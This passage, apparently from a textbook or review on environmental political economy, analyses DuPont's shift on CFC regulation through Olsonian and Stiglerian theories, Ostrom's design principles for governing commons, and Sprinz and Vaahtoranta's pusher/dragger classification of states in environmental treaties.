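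### Olsonian and Stiglerian rules

This last phase is harder to place in Wilson's table than the other two because it is unclear whether the big producers lost anything. Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, compared several environmental policies and proposed a distinction to deal with such cases. In an Olsonian situation, a rule spreads its benefits over many people and concentrates its costs on a few, who mobilise against it more effectively than the beneficiaries mobilise for it. In a Stiglerian situation, the regulated firms benefit from the rule and lobby for it, while its costs are widely spread. Oye and Maxwell expected Olsonian rules to be unstable, because the losers keep trying to undo them, and Stiglerian rules to last.

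They also argued that a government can make an Olsonian rule behave more like a Stiglerian one by compensating the losers. In the five-firm example, a tax of $1 a head would cover the firms' whole loss and leave every citizen $4 better off, and the firms would have no reason to resist. Oye and Maxwell argued that the largest CFC producers didn't need a payment because the ban itself could compensate them.

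### Why a producer may want a ban

DuPont's CFC business had sales of about $600 million a year and, in the early 1980s, earned about 3 percent of that after tax, or roughly $18 million. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. No refrigerator maker would pay that much while CFCs were still on sale, so the substitutes had no market unless regulation restricted CFCs.

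Suppose a worldwide ban takes effect and DuPont's customers buy a third as much of the substitute as they used to buy of CFCs, at six times the price. DuPont's sales double to $1.2 billion. If weaker competition lets it earn 10 percent after tax, it makes $120 million a year. It must first invest in research and factories, and by 1993 DuPont said it had spent more than $500 million on alternatives. At a 10 percent annual cost of capital, that investment costs about $50 million a year, which leaves about $70 million, compared with $18 million from CFCs.

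The result depends on who the rule applies to. In the table below, half of DuPont's customers are in the United States, and the company must invest the full $500 million even if it can sell the substitutes only there. The margin, the volumes and the American share are illustrative.

| Rule | Profit on CFCs | Profit on substitutes | Cost of investment | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $18m | 0 | 0 | $18m |
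| DuPont stops alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban in the United States only | $9m | $60m | $50m | $19m |
| Worldwide ban | 0 | $120m | $50m | $70m |

If DuPont alone stops making CFCs, its customers buy them from someone else. A ban in the United States leaves DuPont about where it started, with $500 million at risk. Only a worldwide ban is clearly attractive to it. A small producer that earns $2 million a year from CFCs and cannot afford to develop a substitute would lose the whole $2 million under the same ban. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* therefore treats DuPont's support for regulation as a way of raising its rivals' costs.

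A production cap alone can also be profitable. If every producer has to halve its output and the price rises by a tenth, a firm that used to make 3 cents on each dollar's worth of CFC makes 13 cents on the same quantity. Even at half the volume, its profit before tax more than doubles, as long as its cost per unit stays the same. Olson had explained why firms struggle to keep to such a scheme privately, but a treaty binds them all. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* quotes Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, as saying about two decades later, when the strategy had already worked, that chemical companies make their money at the beginning and the end of a product's life. Smith reports that DuPont did not take the extra profit at first, and that after 1987 it held its CFC prices down to keep customers who might later buy its substitutes.

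Buyers had little reason to oppose regulation. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFC, a substitute six times as expensive adds $10 to its price, or 2 percent. Appliance makers worried more about having to redesign or scrap equipment, and a slow transition would ease that concern.

On these numbers, the rules of 1987 to 1990 come closest to client politics, because they concentrated benefits on a few large producers and spread costs across everyone who bought a refrigerator or a car. The fit is awkward because client politics is usually quiet, while environmental groups, senators and newspapers followed this contest closely. The general public also gained far more than the producers did, and some user industries faced concentrated costs because they owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that ran on CFCs.

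DuPont could not be sure of a profit in 1986 either. In the example, it would make money if it kept at least a fifth of its old volume but lose $14 million a year if it kept only a tenth. Some of its customers did leave. Spray makers in Europe switched to hydrocarbons, and DuPont lost what Maxwell and Briscoe call the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business when electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards without any CFC-like chemical.

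### What changed DuPont's mind

Each explanation of the reversal names something that was true at the time. The dates help to separate them.

| Possible cause | When it first applied | How DuPont responded |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes would pay if governments banned CFCs everywhere | Late 1970s | Stopped research in the early 1980s |
| American rules alone would favour foreign rivals | 1978 | Opposed further American rules and said any controls should be international |
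| The ozone hole and renewed pressure from the EPA | 1985 to spring 1986 | Accepted a ceiling in September 1986 and revived research |
| A treaty that required a 50 percent cut | September 1987 | Increased research but refused a phase-out on 4 March 1988 |
| The Ozone Trends Panel's report | 15 March 1988 | Promised a phase-out on 24 March |

CFCs had been barely profitable since the 1970s, and DuPont already knew of possible replacements, but for years it responded by cutting costs. Low margins therefore cannot explain why it changed course in 1986, just as the small number of car companies could not explain why Congress passed a safety law in 1966. Some observers have suggested that DuPont was about to lose its patents, but DuPont officials denied it, and according to Smith, the CFC patents expired in the 1940s.

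Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the treaty needed political pressure and scientific knowledge as well as economic incentives. They say that by 1986 DuPont's managers understood that a freeze would lead to a phase-out, because customers in growing markets would not stay loyal to a chemical that might become scarce. They also credit Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who ran the company from 1974 and thought the industry's habit of fighting every environmental law was counterproductive. Under him DuPont helped to draft the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, and in 1980 it broke with its trade association to support a law that made companies pay to clean up hazardous waste. This history makes DuPont's reversal on CFCs less surprising, but the company resisted CFC rules throughout Shapiro's years in charge.

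DuPont's spending casts doubt on any theory that it had a profitable plan from the start. Smith found that until 1988 its research spending on substitutes, as a share of sales, was less than half the company average. The spending then rose quickly. Falkner reports that DuPont spent more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, the largest effort in the industry. In *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?*, Frieherr described how the international agreement had set off a race among large corporations and start-ups. DuPont seems to have made only a small financial commitment in 1986 and a large one after the treaty guaranteed it a market.

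The threat of American rules better explains the timing of 1986. Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. DeSombre argues that American producers wanted uniform international rules because they expected stricter domestic ones that would not apply to their foreign competitors. They had reason to take the threat seriously, because they had already lost most of the aerosol market to a ban that applied only in the United States. In the autumn of 1986, DuPont's managers no longer thought they could avoid new rules. In the table above, that removes the $18 million from carrying on as before and leaves a choice between $19 million and $70 million a year.

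This account does not explain where the threat came from. The Reagan administration had let the previous proposal lapse, and Congress had not passed a new law. Scientists had since discovered the ozone hole, and Thomas and the environmental groups could now speak to a frightened public. The threat therefore depended on the kind of dramatic event that Wilson thought necessary to put a new policy on the agenda.

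DuPont said it had followed the science. Dwight Bedsole, who testified for the company in Congress, said of the March 1988 decision, "Not one time that week did anyone discuss" how it would affect the finances of the business. The dates partly support him. Eleven days before the panel reported, Heckert refused to make dramatic cuts, and nine days after the report he reversed himself. New evidence is the obvious explanation for so quick a change. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, and he and Steed recommended the phase-out as soon as the report was public.

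The science explains DuPont's acceptance of limits in 1986 less well, because researchers were still arguing about what had caused the Antarctic hole. The strongest evidence came in the weeks after governments signed the protocol, when research aircraft found chlorine monoxide over Antarctica. Falkner adds that the panel's report did not determine DuPont's policy in 1988 either. DuPont could have said, as most CFC users did, that the protocol was already a reasonable precaution. The absence of any discussion of money that week does not show that money was irrelevant, because managers had settled the commercial direction two years earlier. Mike Harris of the British producer ICI was unimpressed by the announcement and said it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually disappear.

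Fear of lawsuits is sometimes given as another reason for DuPont's phase-out. DuPont had publicly promised to stop if CFCs proved harmful, so selling them after March 1988 could have looked bad to a jury. But Maxwell and Briscoe and Smith, who all trace the company's decisions closely, don't give liability as a reason, and DuPont kept selling CFCs for at least seven more years. There is more evidence that DuPont was concerned about its reputation. Maxwell and Briscoe report that a DuPont vice-president they identify as Malloy urged his colleagues to announce the phase-out before a competitor did, so that DuPont would get most of the credit. CFCs were only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales, and a chemical company with many other products to defend had good reason not to risk its standing with Congress over them.

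Hoechst was in a similar position. CFCs brought in around DM 200 million, about 0.5 percent of its turnover of some DM 40 billion, and it was already moving from cheap bulk chemicals to specialised ones. Greenpeace campaigned hard against the company, but Falkner points out that Hoechst had decided on a phase-out before the campaign peaked in the summer of 1989.

Falkner uses cases like this to argue that conflict among firms mattered more than the power of business as a whole. DuPont broke with the other producers in 1986 and again in 1988, and each time governments found it easier to propose stricter rules. The producers then disagreed about what should replace CFCs. DuPont and Atochem expanded production of HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, while also developing HFCs, which do none. ICI preferred to move directly to HFCs. Governments later divided along similar lines, with European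 governments pressing for an earlier end to HCFCs than the United States wanted.

Falkner's explanation usefully corrects the arithmetic of concentrated and diffuse costs, which treats "the industry" as a few firms with similar interests. It also gives an unexpected example of what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. A worldwide market for substitutes was a collective good for every large producer, and DuPont, with the biggest share, did much of the work of obtaining it. European producers, who at first suspected DuPont of having made a secret technical breakthrough, eventually shared the benefits of a treaty they had tried to weaken. Falkner's explanation works best for the period after 1987, when governments were deciding how fast to tighten the rules. It does not explain why DuPont broke with the other producers when it did.

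The order of events therefore suggests that DuPont accepted limits because of public alarm over the ozone hole and the prospect of American rules, and that it favored setting them by international treaty because of its commercial position. The panel's report then brought the end date forward. DuPont would probably have asked for a weaker treaty if it had lacked profitable substitutes, and it would have gone on selling CFCs if the public had not been alarmed.

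### Which theory predicted the outcome

A reader of Olson in 1980 who knew how few companies produced CFCs would have correctly predicted the stalemate of the next five years, but not the reversal in the five years after that. Stigler's theory did not predict the reversal either, because he expected industries to seek rules that benefit them, and DuPont had opposed this one for more than a decade. Once the substitutes were on sale, the outcome appeared to fit Stigler's theory closely, because the rule had removed a cheap competing product and favoured companies with large research budgets over small producers.

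Wilson's book appeared in the year of the EPA's failed proposal, and it comes closest to a forecast. A reader who put a general CFC ban in the entrepreneurial cell would have expected it to fail until some shocking event and a few determined advocates revived it, which is what happened in 1985 and 1986. Wilson gave no way to predict the event, and he did not expect the main target of such a campaign to end up on the same side as the campaigners. In the car-safety case, the manufacturers accepted the law in public but spent years fighting its details. DuPont executives, by contrast, urged the EPA in 1991 to speed up the CFC timetable.

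In 1990 Congress took back part of the CFC producers' gains. This is consistent with Peltzman's version of capture theory, in which producers never get everything they want, but not with Stigler's starkest version. A new tax on CFCs started at $1.37 a pound and reached $5.35 by 1995. According to DeSombre, the tax tripled the price of many ozone-depleting chemicals, which implies that a pound of an ordinary CFC would otherwise have cost about $2.70. Congress also restricted HCFCs against the wishes of DuPont, which had hoped to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with them.

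Oye and Maxwell distinguished Olsonian from Stiglerian regulation in 1994, when the producers' gains were already visible. Their distinction describes the outcome well, and the repeated tightening of the treaty fits their claim that rules which benefit the regulated firms tend to last. But to use it to forecast that outcome in 1980, an analyst would have had to call the EPA's proposal Stiglerian when it appeared. DuPont, which knew its margins and laboratory results better than any outsider could, treated the proposal as a loss. This was right at the time because the proposal covered only the United States and might well have failed. Whether a ban is Olsonian or Stiglerian for a producer depends partly on how likely the ban is and how many countries it will cover, which the theory is supposed to help predict.

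Analysts can still use the distinction in advance if they ask early whether the regulated product earns much, whether its largest producers can make the replacement, and whether customers will have to buy the replacement from them. Maxwell and Briscoe made a prediction of this kind in 1997. They warned that the Montreal Protocol was a poor model for climate policy because the companies that would pay for climate policy had no comparable new product to sell, and because the costs would be concentrated while the benefits were widely spread.

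## Ostrom's conditions for cooperation, 1990 to 2010

The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol had no authority above them to enforce it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom had long studied people in a similar position on a much smaller scale, such as herders, fishers and farmers who share a resource and make their own rules for using it. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, argued that many such groups have looked after pastures, forests and canals for centuries without dividing them into private plots or handing them to a government.

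Economists call a resource common-pool when it is difficult to keep people out and whatever one person takes is unavailable to everyone else. A repaired canal is like one of Olson's collective goods because it benefits every farmer along it, but water spread on one field cannot irrigate another. Users can therefore damage the resource by taking too much or by doing too little to maintain it.

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin had described the first danger as the "tragedy of the commons". In his example, each herder on an open pasture gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so they all keep adding animals until they ruin the land. Ostrom thought this model and Olson's were sound for people who cannot talk to one another, do not trust one another and cannot change the rules. She objected to advisers who assumed that everyone sharing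 a resource was in that position and then recommended state control or private ownership as the only solution.

### A regulator who makes mistakes

Ostrom illustrated the problem with two herders who share a meadow. If both limit their herds, each earns 10. If both overgraze, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. Whatever one herder does, the other does better by overgrazing, so both overgraze and earn nothing. An agency that fines overgrazers 2 solves the problem in theory, because a herder who overgrazes alone then earns 9, less than the 10 he would earn by limiting his herd.

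Now suppose the agency fines 70 percent of overgrazers but also wrongly fines 30 percent of careful herders. With a careful neighbour, a herder earns 9.4 on average by holding back and 9.6 by overgrazing. Both therefore overgraze again, and each pays an average of 1.4 in fines, which leaves them worse off than with no agency. To deter overgrazing with a fine of 2, the agency must be more than 50 percentage points more likely to fine an overgrazer than a careful herder. A larger fine would lower that threshold, but careful herders would lose more when wrongly fined.

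The herders could instead write their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. Each gains 10 from mutual restraint, so together they would be better off if the fee were below 20. They also see the meadow and each other's animals every day. Ostrom did not think this always works, because herders can misjudge how many animals the land can support and their enforcement can break down.

Outside control can also destroy arrangements that already work. When Nepal nationalised its forests to protect them, villagers who had managed local woods felt they had lost control and began to overuse them. The government started to reverse the policy in 1978.

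### Rules and penalties in Törbel, Japan and Alanya

In 1483 the residents of Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, formed an association to regulate their summer pasture, forests and waste land. An outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to the commons. A rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter. The official who enforced it could levy substantial fines and keep half the money. Cheating was hard to hide, because the villagers counted the cows at the start of the summer to work out each family's share of the cheese.

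The cattle owners meet every year to discuss rules and elect officials. They also maintain the paths and clear avalanche damage, usually in proportion to the number of animals they send. The anthropologist Robert Netting, whose research Ostrom used, reported that the winter rule was still in force nearly five centuries later and that the land had kept its productivity.

Japanese villages that shared mountain land are a better example of graduated penalties. The political scientist Margaret McKean described how mounted "detectives" patrolled the land when it was closed to harvesting. They might let an occasional offender off with a payment of cash and sake. More serious offenders lost what they had cut and had to pay the village to get their tools and horses back, and in extreme cases the village could banish them. One detective came upon thirty people, some of them heads of leading households,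 cutting poles before the official opening day. They thought the headman had set the date so late that they might lose their vegetable crop. The village fined them, but took the money as a donation to the school.

The fishery at Alanya, in Turkey, is much younger. In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers were competing for the best spots, sometimes violently. After a decade of experiments, they had named and mapped every site. Each September they draw lots for starting places. Every day until January each boat moves one site to the east, and from then until May one site to the west, so everyone gets a turn at the best spots. A fisher who takes a good spot out of turn will meet the fisher assigned to it. Ostrom still rated the system "fragile", partly because it did not limit the number of boats.

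### The eight design principles

The rules differed so much from place to place that no particular rule could explain why some arrangements lasted. Ostrom looked instead for features that the long-lived ones shared, and proposed eight:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules about taking from the resource suit local conditions, and people who take more contribute more.
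3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Those who check on the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In large systems, small groups run local matters and belong to larger bodies that handle wider ones.

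Ostrom called her list of design principles speculative and declined to claim that any of them was necessary. She had chosen her first cases because they had lasted, so a critic could object that failed institutions might have had the same features. To address this, she also studied failures. None of the failed systems in her book had more than three of the principles, while the long-lived ones had nearly all of those that applied to them. This weakens the objection but does not eliminate it, because she compared only about a dozen places and did not choose them at random.

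### Who pays to monitor and punish

Enforcing a rule is itself a collective good. Someone who wants to free ride on other people's restraint also wants to free ride on their patrols. This second-order free rider problem has the same form as the contest between five firms and 100 million people. The philosopher Jon Elster observed that punishing someone is costly to the punisher, while the benefits are spread over the whole group.

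Suppose 100 farmers share a canal and a thief takes $100 worth of water, $1 from each. A patrol that would stop him costs $10, so no farmer gains by patrolling alone. If the farmers take turns to irrigate, however, anyone who overruns his turn takes the whole $100 from the next farmer in line, who is already waiting at the gate and has good reason to object. The rotation concentrates the loss on one person, who can watch for theft with almost no effort. Alanya's rotation of fishing spots does the same.

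Where monitoring takes extra work, the monitor may get a reward, such as half the fine in Törbel, sake in Japan or the respect of neighbours. Ostrom added that monitors also benefit from learning whether others are complying, because most users are willing to obey the rules as long as most others do. A farmer who watches the canal and catches nobody has still learned that others are not taking advantage of his restraint.

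Light penalties fit this kind of conditional cooperation. A small fine reminds an ordinarily honest neighbour of the rule and reassures everyone else, whereas a heavy one might turn him against the system. Enforcers can be even more lenient in an emergency. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one Japanese village was secretly taking wood. Inspectors kept quiet because they thought the hardship was temporary, and the commons survived. But in another village, during a drought, one breach of a dike could have done so much harm that all the men patrolled together every night.

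Ostrom's conditions explain how enforcement continues better than how it begins. She acknowledged that nobody knows who first proposed the rules in Törbel or Japan, and studied water users near Los Angeles whose early efforts were on record. They began with a small voluntary association that collected reliable information about the groundwater they were overusing. They later negotiated limits on pumping, with help from courts and state agencies. Starting with a low-cost step reduces the problem of who pays first, though these users also had a legal system that could make their agreements binding.

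### Tests of the principles

Twenty years later, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 studies that had evaluated the principles directly or indirectly in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. The 82 empirical studies were clearly more supportive than the nine theoretical ones, whose median score was 2.

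They also recorded, for 77 cases, whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. Every principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it. Support was strongest for having monitors who are users or answer to them. Of the 28 cases with such monitors, 27 succeeded, compared with two of the ten without them. Support was weakest for nesting, with success in 27 of the 40 cases that had it and four of the 11 that did not. Many failed communities also had the right to organise, which suggests that freedom from outside interference helps but is far from enough.

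The review relied on the original researchers' reports, many of which omitted some of the principles. Only 38 of the 77 cases had usable information about whether monitors were accountable. A correlation may also reflect reverse causation. One study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, and the researchers concluded that villagers hire guards when a forest is already degraded.

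Some critics objected to the principles themselves. Herders in the Sahel often negotiate access as conditions change, so fixed boundaries and membership would not suit them. Others warned that local elites can take over a village assembly that is participatory on paper. A study in Zimbabwe found that people preferred spending time on reaching consensus to imposing penalties, and that the village with the most successful water supply also cooperated in many other ways. These objections make it risky to use the principles as a blueprint. In 2016, Jacopo Baggio and colleagues analysed combinations of principles in 69 cases and found that a good fit between rules and local conditions mattered in fisheries, forests and irrigation alike. Clear membership mattered more for resources that move, such as fish, while monitoring mattered more for those that stay in place.

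### Group size and inequality

Size did not predict success among Ostrom's cases. The 100 fishers of Alanya organised, while the 200 or so of Mawelle, in Sri Lanka, failed. Yet four Spanish irrigation systems with between 2,400 and 13,500 farmers lasted for centuries. The larger systems consisted of small groups, each organised around its own stretch of canal. In the Philippines, a federation of nine irrigation associations divided its work among teams of five to ten people. FAO's *The twin issues of group size and homogeneity* adds the example of the Kuna people of Panama, who set up a protected area of 600 square kilometres in the 1980s with the help of strong leaders and shared norms.

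Amy Poteete and Ostrom reviewed the field research on forests in 2004 and found that neither group size nor inequality had a uniform effect on cooperation. In the Kumaon hills of India, for instance, Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal had found that medium-sized groups were better at providing guards than small ones, which struggled to raise the money, or large ones, which struggled to organise. Poteete and Ostrom also pointed out that a well-run group attracts or keeps members, so where large groups do well, their size may be a result of their success rather than its cause.

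*The contested role of heterogeneity in collective action* (2001) found that differences among members of 18 Nepalese forest groups did not reliably predict how much they cooperated. Good rules could overcome the differences if the people who controlled rule-making stood to gain from improving the rules. *Heterogeneity and Common Pool Resources*, a study of 54 communities in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh, found that differences in wealth, social identity and interest in the forest could each affect cooperation, but not in a simple or linear way. A rich member may pay for a fence that benefits everyone, or may use that wealth to keep others out.

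### The Montreal Protocol as a commons

Ostrom limited her 1990 study to resources that each lay within a single country and had between 50 and 15,000 users. Applying her principles to a treaty extends them beyond the cases she studied, but governments that share an atmosphere face the same questions about membership, monitoring and punishment.

| Ostrom's principle | Closest feature of the Montreal Protocol |
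|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Members restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty |
| Rules that fit conditions | Developing countries that used little CFC had ten extra years to comply |
| Participation in rule-making | Members meet every year and can vote to tighten existing limits |
| Accountable monitoring | Governments report their production and trade each year |
| Graduated penalties | Non-compliance can bring help, then a caution, then loss of treaty privileges |
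| Dispute settlement | A committee of ten members seeks an agreed remedy |
| Right to organise | No higher authority exists to object |
| Nested bodies | National governments choose their own rules for firms, and the Multilateral Fund pays for ozone offices in developing countries |

The trade measures dealt with free riding. In the earlier example of ten countries, a country with one of the five firms was $10 million better off outside the agreement. If it also lost more than that in trade by staying out, it would do better to join. Trade penalties usually hurt the country that imposes them as well, but a government that kept out foreign CFCs protected its own firms' sales of substitutes. Like the Törbel official who kept half the fines, it had a private reason to enforce the rule.

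The Multilateral Fund addressed a different problem, which was that some poorer countries could expect to lose by giving up cheap refrigerants even if nobody cheated. Industrialised countries agreed in 1990 to pay the extra cost of switching, and rich and poor countries had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran the Fund. China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

Members of the Montreal Protocol have used its non-compliance procedure much as a village would treat a member who broke its rules. In 1995 Russia and several of its neighbours said they would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other members asked them for regular data, restricted Russia's exports and supported further aid, rather than expelling them. Donors later helped pay to close the Russian factories, which stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000.

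Governments' own reports are a weak form of monitoring, because a government may not know about illegal production or may not admit it. Atmospheric measurements can provide an independent check. In 2018 scientists used them to show that emissions of CFC-11, once widely used in foam, had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

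The protocol fits the principles well, but this is only modest evidence that the principles caused its success. The right features are easier to find in a treaty once everyone knows it worked. States need no permission to make a treaty, so treaties meet the seventh principle almost automatically. The big producers also had substitutes to sell, and without those substitutes the same committees might have achieved much less.

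### Polycentric action on climate

Greenhouse gases come from billions of engines, boilers, farms and factories, and no treaty can keep an outsider from using the atmosphere. In 1999 Ostrom and four colleagues wrote in *Science* that lessons from villages would be hard to apply to the whole world, because global resources have far more users from many cultures, conditions change faster, and there is only one planet on which to test the rules.

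In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* (Ostrom 2009), a paper for the World Bank, Ostrom proposed a "polycentric" approach, in which many independent centres of decision act at different levels, from households and cities to states and groups of countries, instead of relying on a single global agreement. She argued that policies adopted only at the global scale are unlikely to create enough trust among citizens and firms, and that a single global authority would be weak because of free riding. In her view, small and medium-sized units could build commitment more easily, try different methods and compare results, provided that information networks and monitoring linked them.

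She also questioned the assumption that all the benefits of cutting emissions are global, and repeated the argument in an article in 2010. Burning less coal cleans the local air, and insulating a house lowers its fuel bill. If a city can insulate its buildings for $10 million, save $8 million in fuel and gain $3 million in better health, it comes out $1 million ahead even if no other city does anything. Its next project might also cost $10 million but bring $6 million in local benefits and $20 million in climate benefits, nearly all of them to people elsewhere. The world would gain $16 million, but the city would lose about $4 million, so it would have no financial reason to go ahead. Local benefits can therefore motivate some projects, but Olson's problem of too little provision remains.

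Ostrom recognised that free riding would continue and that emissions might move from strict places to lax ones. In 2009, a group of north-eastern American states put a joint cap on power-station emissions, and the results support her view of both the promise and the risk of such efforts. Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff found in 2018 that coal plants in the member states cut their output while gas plants in neighbouring states increased theirs. The increase offset some of the reduction in emissions, though gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal.

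Supporters have continued to develop Ostrom's case. Cole (2015), in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*, credits her with leading the search for workable policies below the global level after international negotiations had made little progress. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* lists six advantages, including competition and cooperation among decision-makers and a greater sense of legitimacy. These are reasons to expect good results, but testing whether the approach works would require comparing how much each city or state cut its emissions with how much it would have cut anyway.

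Villagers also meet the people they depend on, an advantage that a network of cities cannot reproduce. In laboratory experiments on shared resources, Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker found that groups did much better once members could talk, even when their promises were not enforceable. Mayors and ministers can talk too, but they represent millions of people who will never talk to each other, and their successors may not feel bound by earlier agreements.

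Organised producers are a further difficulty, which Ostrom's own cases foreshadowed. In Mawelle, some fishers persuaded national officials not to enforce a rule that would have kept new boats out, and the fishery became badly overcrowded. Ostrom later acknowledged that local elites can dominate a self-governing group, and argued that overlapping authorities give the other members somewhere to appeal. But companies can appeal too, and a firm that loses in a city council can ask the state legislature to overrule the city.

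The 1990 study had also left out resources whose users can do serious harm to outsiders, and groups that can form a cartel. Farmers who drain their own canal suffer for it, so each of them has some reason to accept a limit. A coal company whose smoke drifts over other people's houses has no such reason, because the residents bear most of the damage.

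## Which states push for environmental treaties, from 1994

In the 1970s, sulphur from British and West German power stations drifted to Scandinavia and fell as acid rain. Norway and Sweden wanted an international agreement to stop it, but Britain did not. A treaty would have given the Scandinavians cleaner lakes largely at other countries' expense, and Britain would have paid to clean lakes that were mostly abroad. The dispute was much like the one between residents and the coal company upwind of them, except that no legislature could overrule either side.

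Volker von Prittwitz, a German political scientist, argued that a government's position depends on the balance between polluters, victims of pollution, and firms that sell cleaner substitutes or equipment. Sprinz (1992), in *The Impact of International and Domestic Factors*, gives the nuclear industry as an example of the last group, since it competes with coal-fired power stations. Sprinz also describes Sunneva Sætevik's study of the North Sea, in which countries that received more pollution than they sent out favoured stricter rules. The difference between pollution received and sent explained countries' positions better than the vulnerability of their own waters did.

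### Vulnerability and abatement cost

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, reduced the matter to two quantities. A country's ecological vulnerability is how much harm the problem does to it. Its abatement cost is what it would have to spend on reducing its pollution, which they measured as a share of national product so that large and small economies could be compared. Rating each as high or low gives four positions:

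| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

A pusher is a state that suffers serious environmental damage and can reduce it cheaply, so it wants strict rules. A dragger would pay a great deal to prevent harm that falls mostly on others. An intermediate wants the problem solved but faces high costs, and a bystander could act cheaply but has little reason to. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expected pushers to demand the strictest treaty, draggers the weakest, and the other two something in between.

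The table resembles Wilson's, but Wilson asked how widely a policy's costs and benefits are spread within a country. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta asked how large they are for the country as a whole. A country could be a pusher even if the entire cost fell on one domestic company that opposed the treaty.

"High" and "low" are also relative. Suppose a treaty would cost country A 0.2 percent of its national income and save it 2 percent, and would cost country B 0.1 percent and save it 3 percent. Both should sign. But if the dividing lines run through the averages, A has a high cost and low vulnerability, which makes it a dragger. The classification can therefore predict which countries will be keener than others, but not whether they will reach an agreement. In *National Self-interest* (2002), a later restatement, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta suggested measuring many pollution problems on a common scale,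 so that a problem that was unusually cheap to solve would have many pushers.

### The ozone and sulphur tests

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the theory on two treaties, the 1987 Montreal Protocol and the 1985 Helsinki Protocol. Governments that joined the Helsinki Protocol promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993.

For ozone, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta measured vulnerability by skin cancer rates. They acknowledged that skin cancer has other causes and that they had too few countries to separate them statistically. They also lacked mid-1970s rates for Austria and the Netherlands. They deliberately relied on what decision-makers could have known in the early 1980s, before anyone realised that the ozone layer thins most near the poles.

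The predictions were largely right. Finland, Norway and Sweden were pushers from early on and proposed international limits on CFCs in 1983, two years before the announcement of the Antarctic ozone hole. But two important countries, West Germany (predicted to be a dragger) and the United States (predicted to be an intermediate), supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta measured vulnerability to sulphur by the critical load, the amount of acid that soils and lakes can absorb without lasting damage. The critical load maps they used dated from 1991, six years after the treaty. They called this a second-best choice and defended it by arguing that earlier cuts had not much improved the ecosystems' condition. For costs, they used estimates by Markus Amann and Gabor Kornai of what each European country would pay to control sulphur dioxide. They left out the smallest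 countries, as well as Canada, the United States and Turkey, which the European monitoring network covered poorly or not at all.

The theory did worse here. It explained the pushers well, but most countries in the other three groups did little, whatever their vulnerability and costs. Sprinz's 1992 paper had reported "substantial support" for the classification in both cases. The later summary is more modest and probably more reliable, since four categories are of limited use if countries in three of them behave alike.

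The sulphur treaty also shows how much a country's abatement cost depends on a treaty's wording. Negotiators chose the 30 percent cut for political reasons, not because ecologists had calculated that it would be enough. Britain objected to the 1980 baseline because it had already cut its emissions in the 1970s and would easily have met the target with a baseline early in that decade. Its Department of the Environment was willing to sign anyway, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it.

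In his statistical work on acid rain, Sprinz found that a country's support for treaties was more closely associated with the cost of regulation and access to technology than with the flow of pollution across its borders. His dissertation, *Why Countries Support International Environmental Agreements* (1992), found evidence for both pollution-based and domestic political explanations.

### Why West Germany and the United States supported deep cuts

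Sprinz and Vaahtoranta explain changes of position mainly by falling abatement costs. New technology lowers these costs and moves a country up the table, from dragger to bystander or from intermediate to pusher. In the ozone case, they found that countries accepted stricter rules as costs fell. West Germany announced in 1990 that it would stop using CFCs by 1995, after its government concluded that alternatives were close to commercially feasible for nearly every use. Countries whose firms hoped to sell the new technology had another reason to want strict rules on both ozone and sulphur.

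The fall in cost explains the American position better than the West German one. The American government expected high damage from ozone loss, so it became a pusher once the cost fell. A fall in cost alone would have made West Germany a bystander, which explains why it stopped objecting but not why it became enthusiastic. Its perceived vulnerability must have risen as well. Something similar had happened with acid rain, when West Germans learned in the early 1980s how badly their own forests were damaged and their government changed its policy. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that governments respond to the risks they perceive, and that these perceptions can change while the environment stays the same.

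The timing causes more difficulty because DuPont spent heavily on substitutes only after the treaty had guaranteed a market. The treaty therefore caused part of the fall in cost. A government could reasonably expect cheap substitutes only if it expected a worldwide treaty.

The two sides also wanted different kinds of limits. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had already restricted CFC sprays and proposed that everyone else do the same. The European Community, whose factories had spare capacity, preferred a cap on production capacity. Each side favoured the rule that would cost it least. A single scale from dragger to pusher does not capture this kind of dispute, because both sides could claim to be asking for controls.

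### Tests on climate policy

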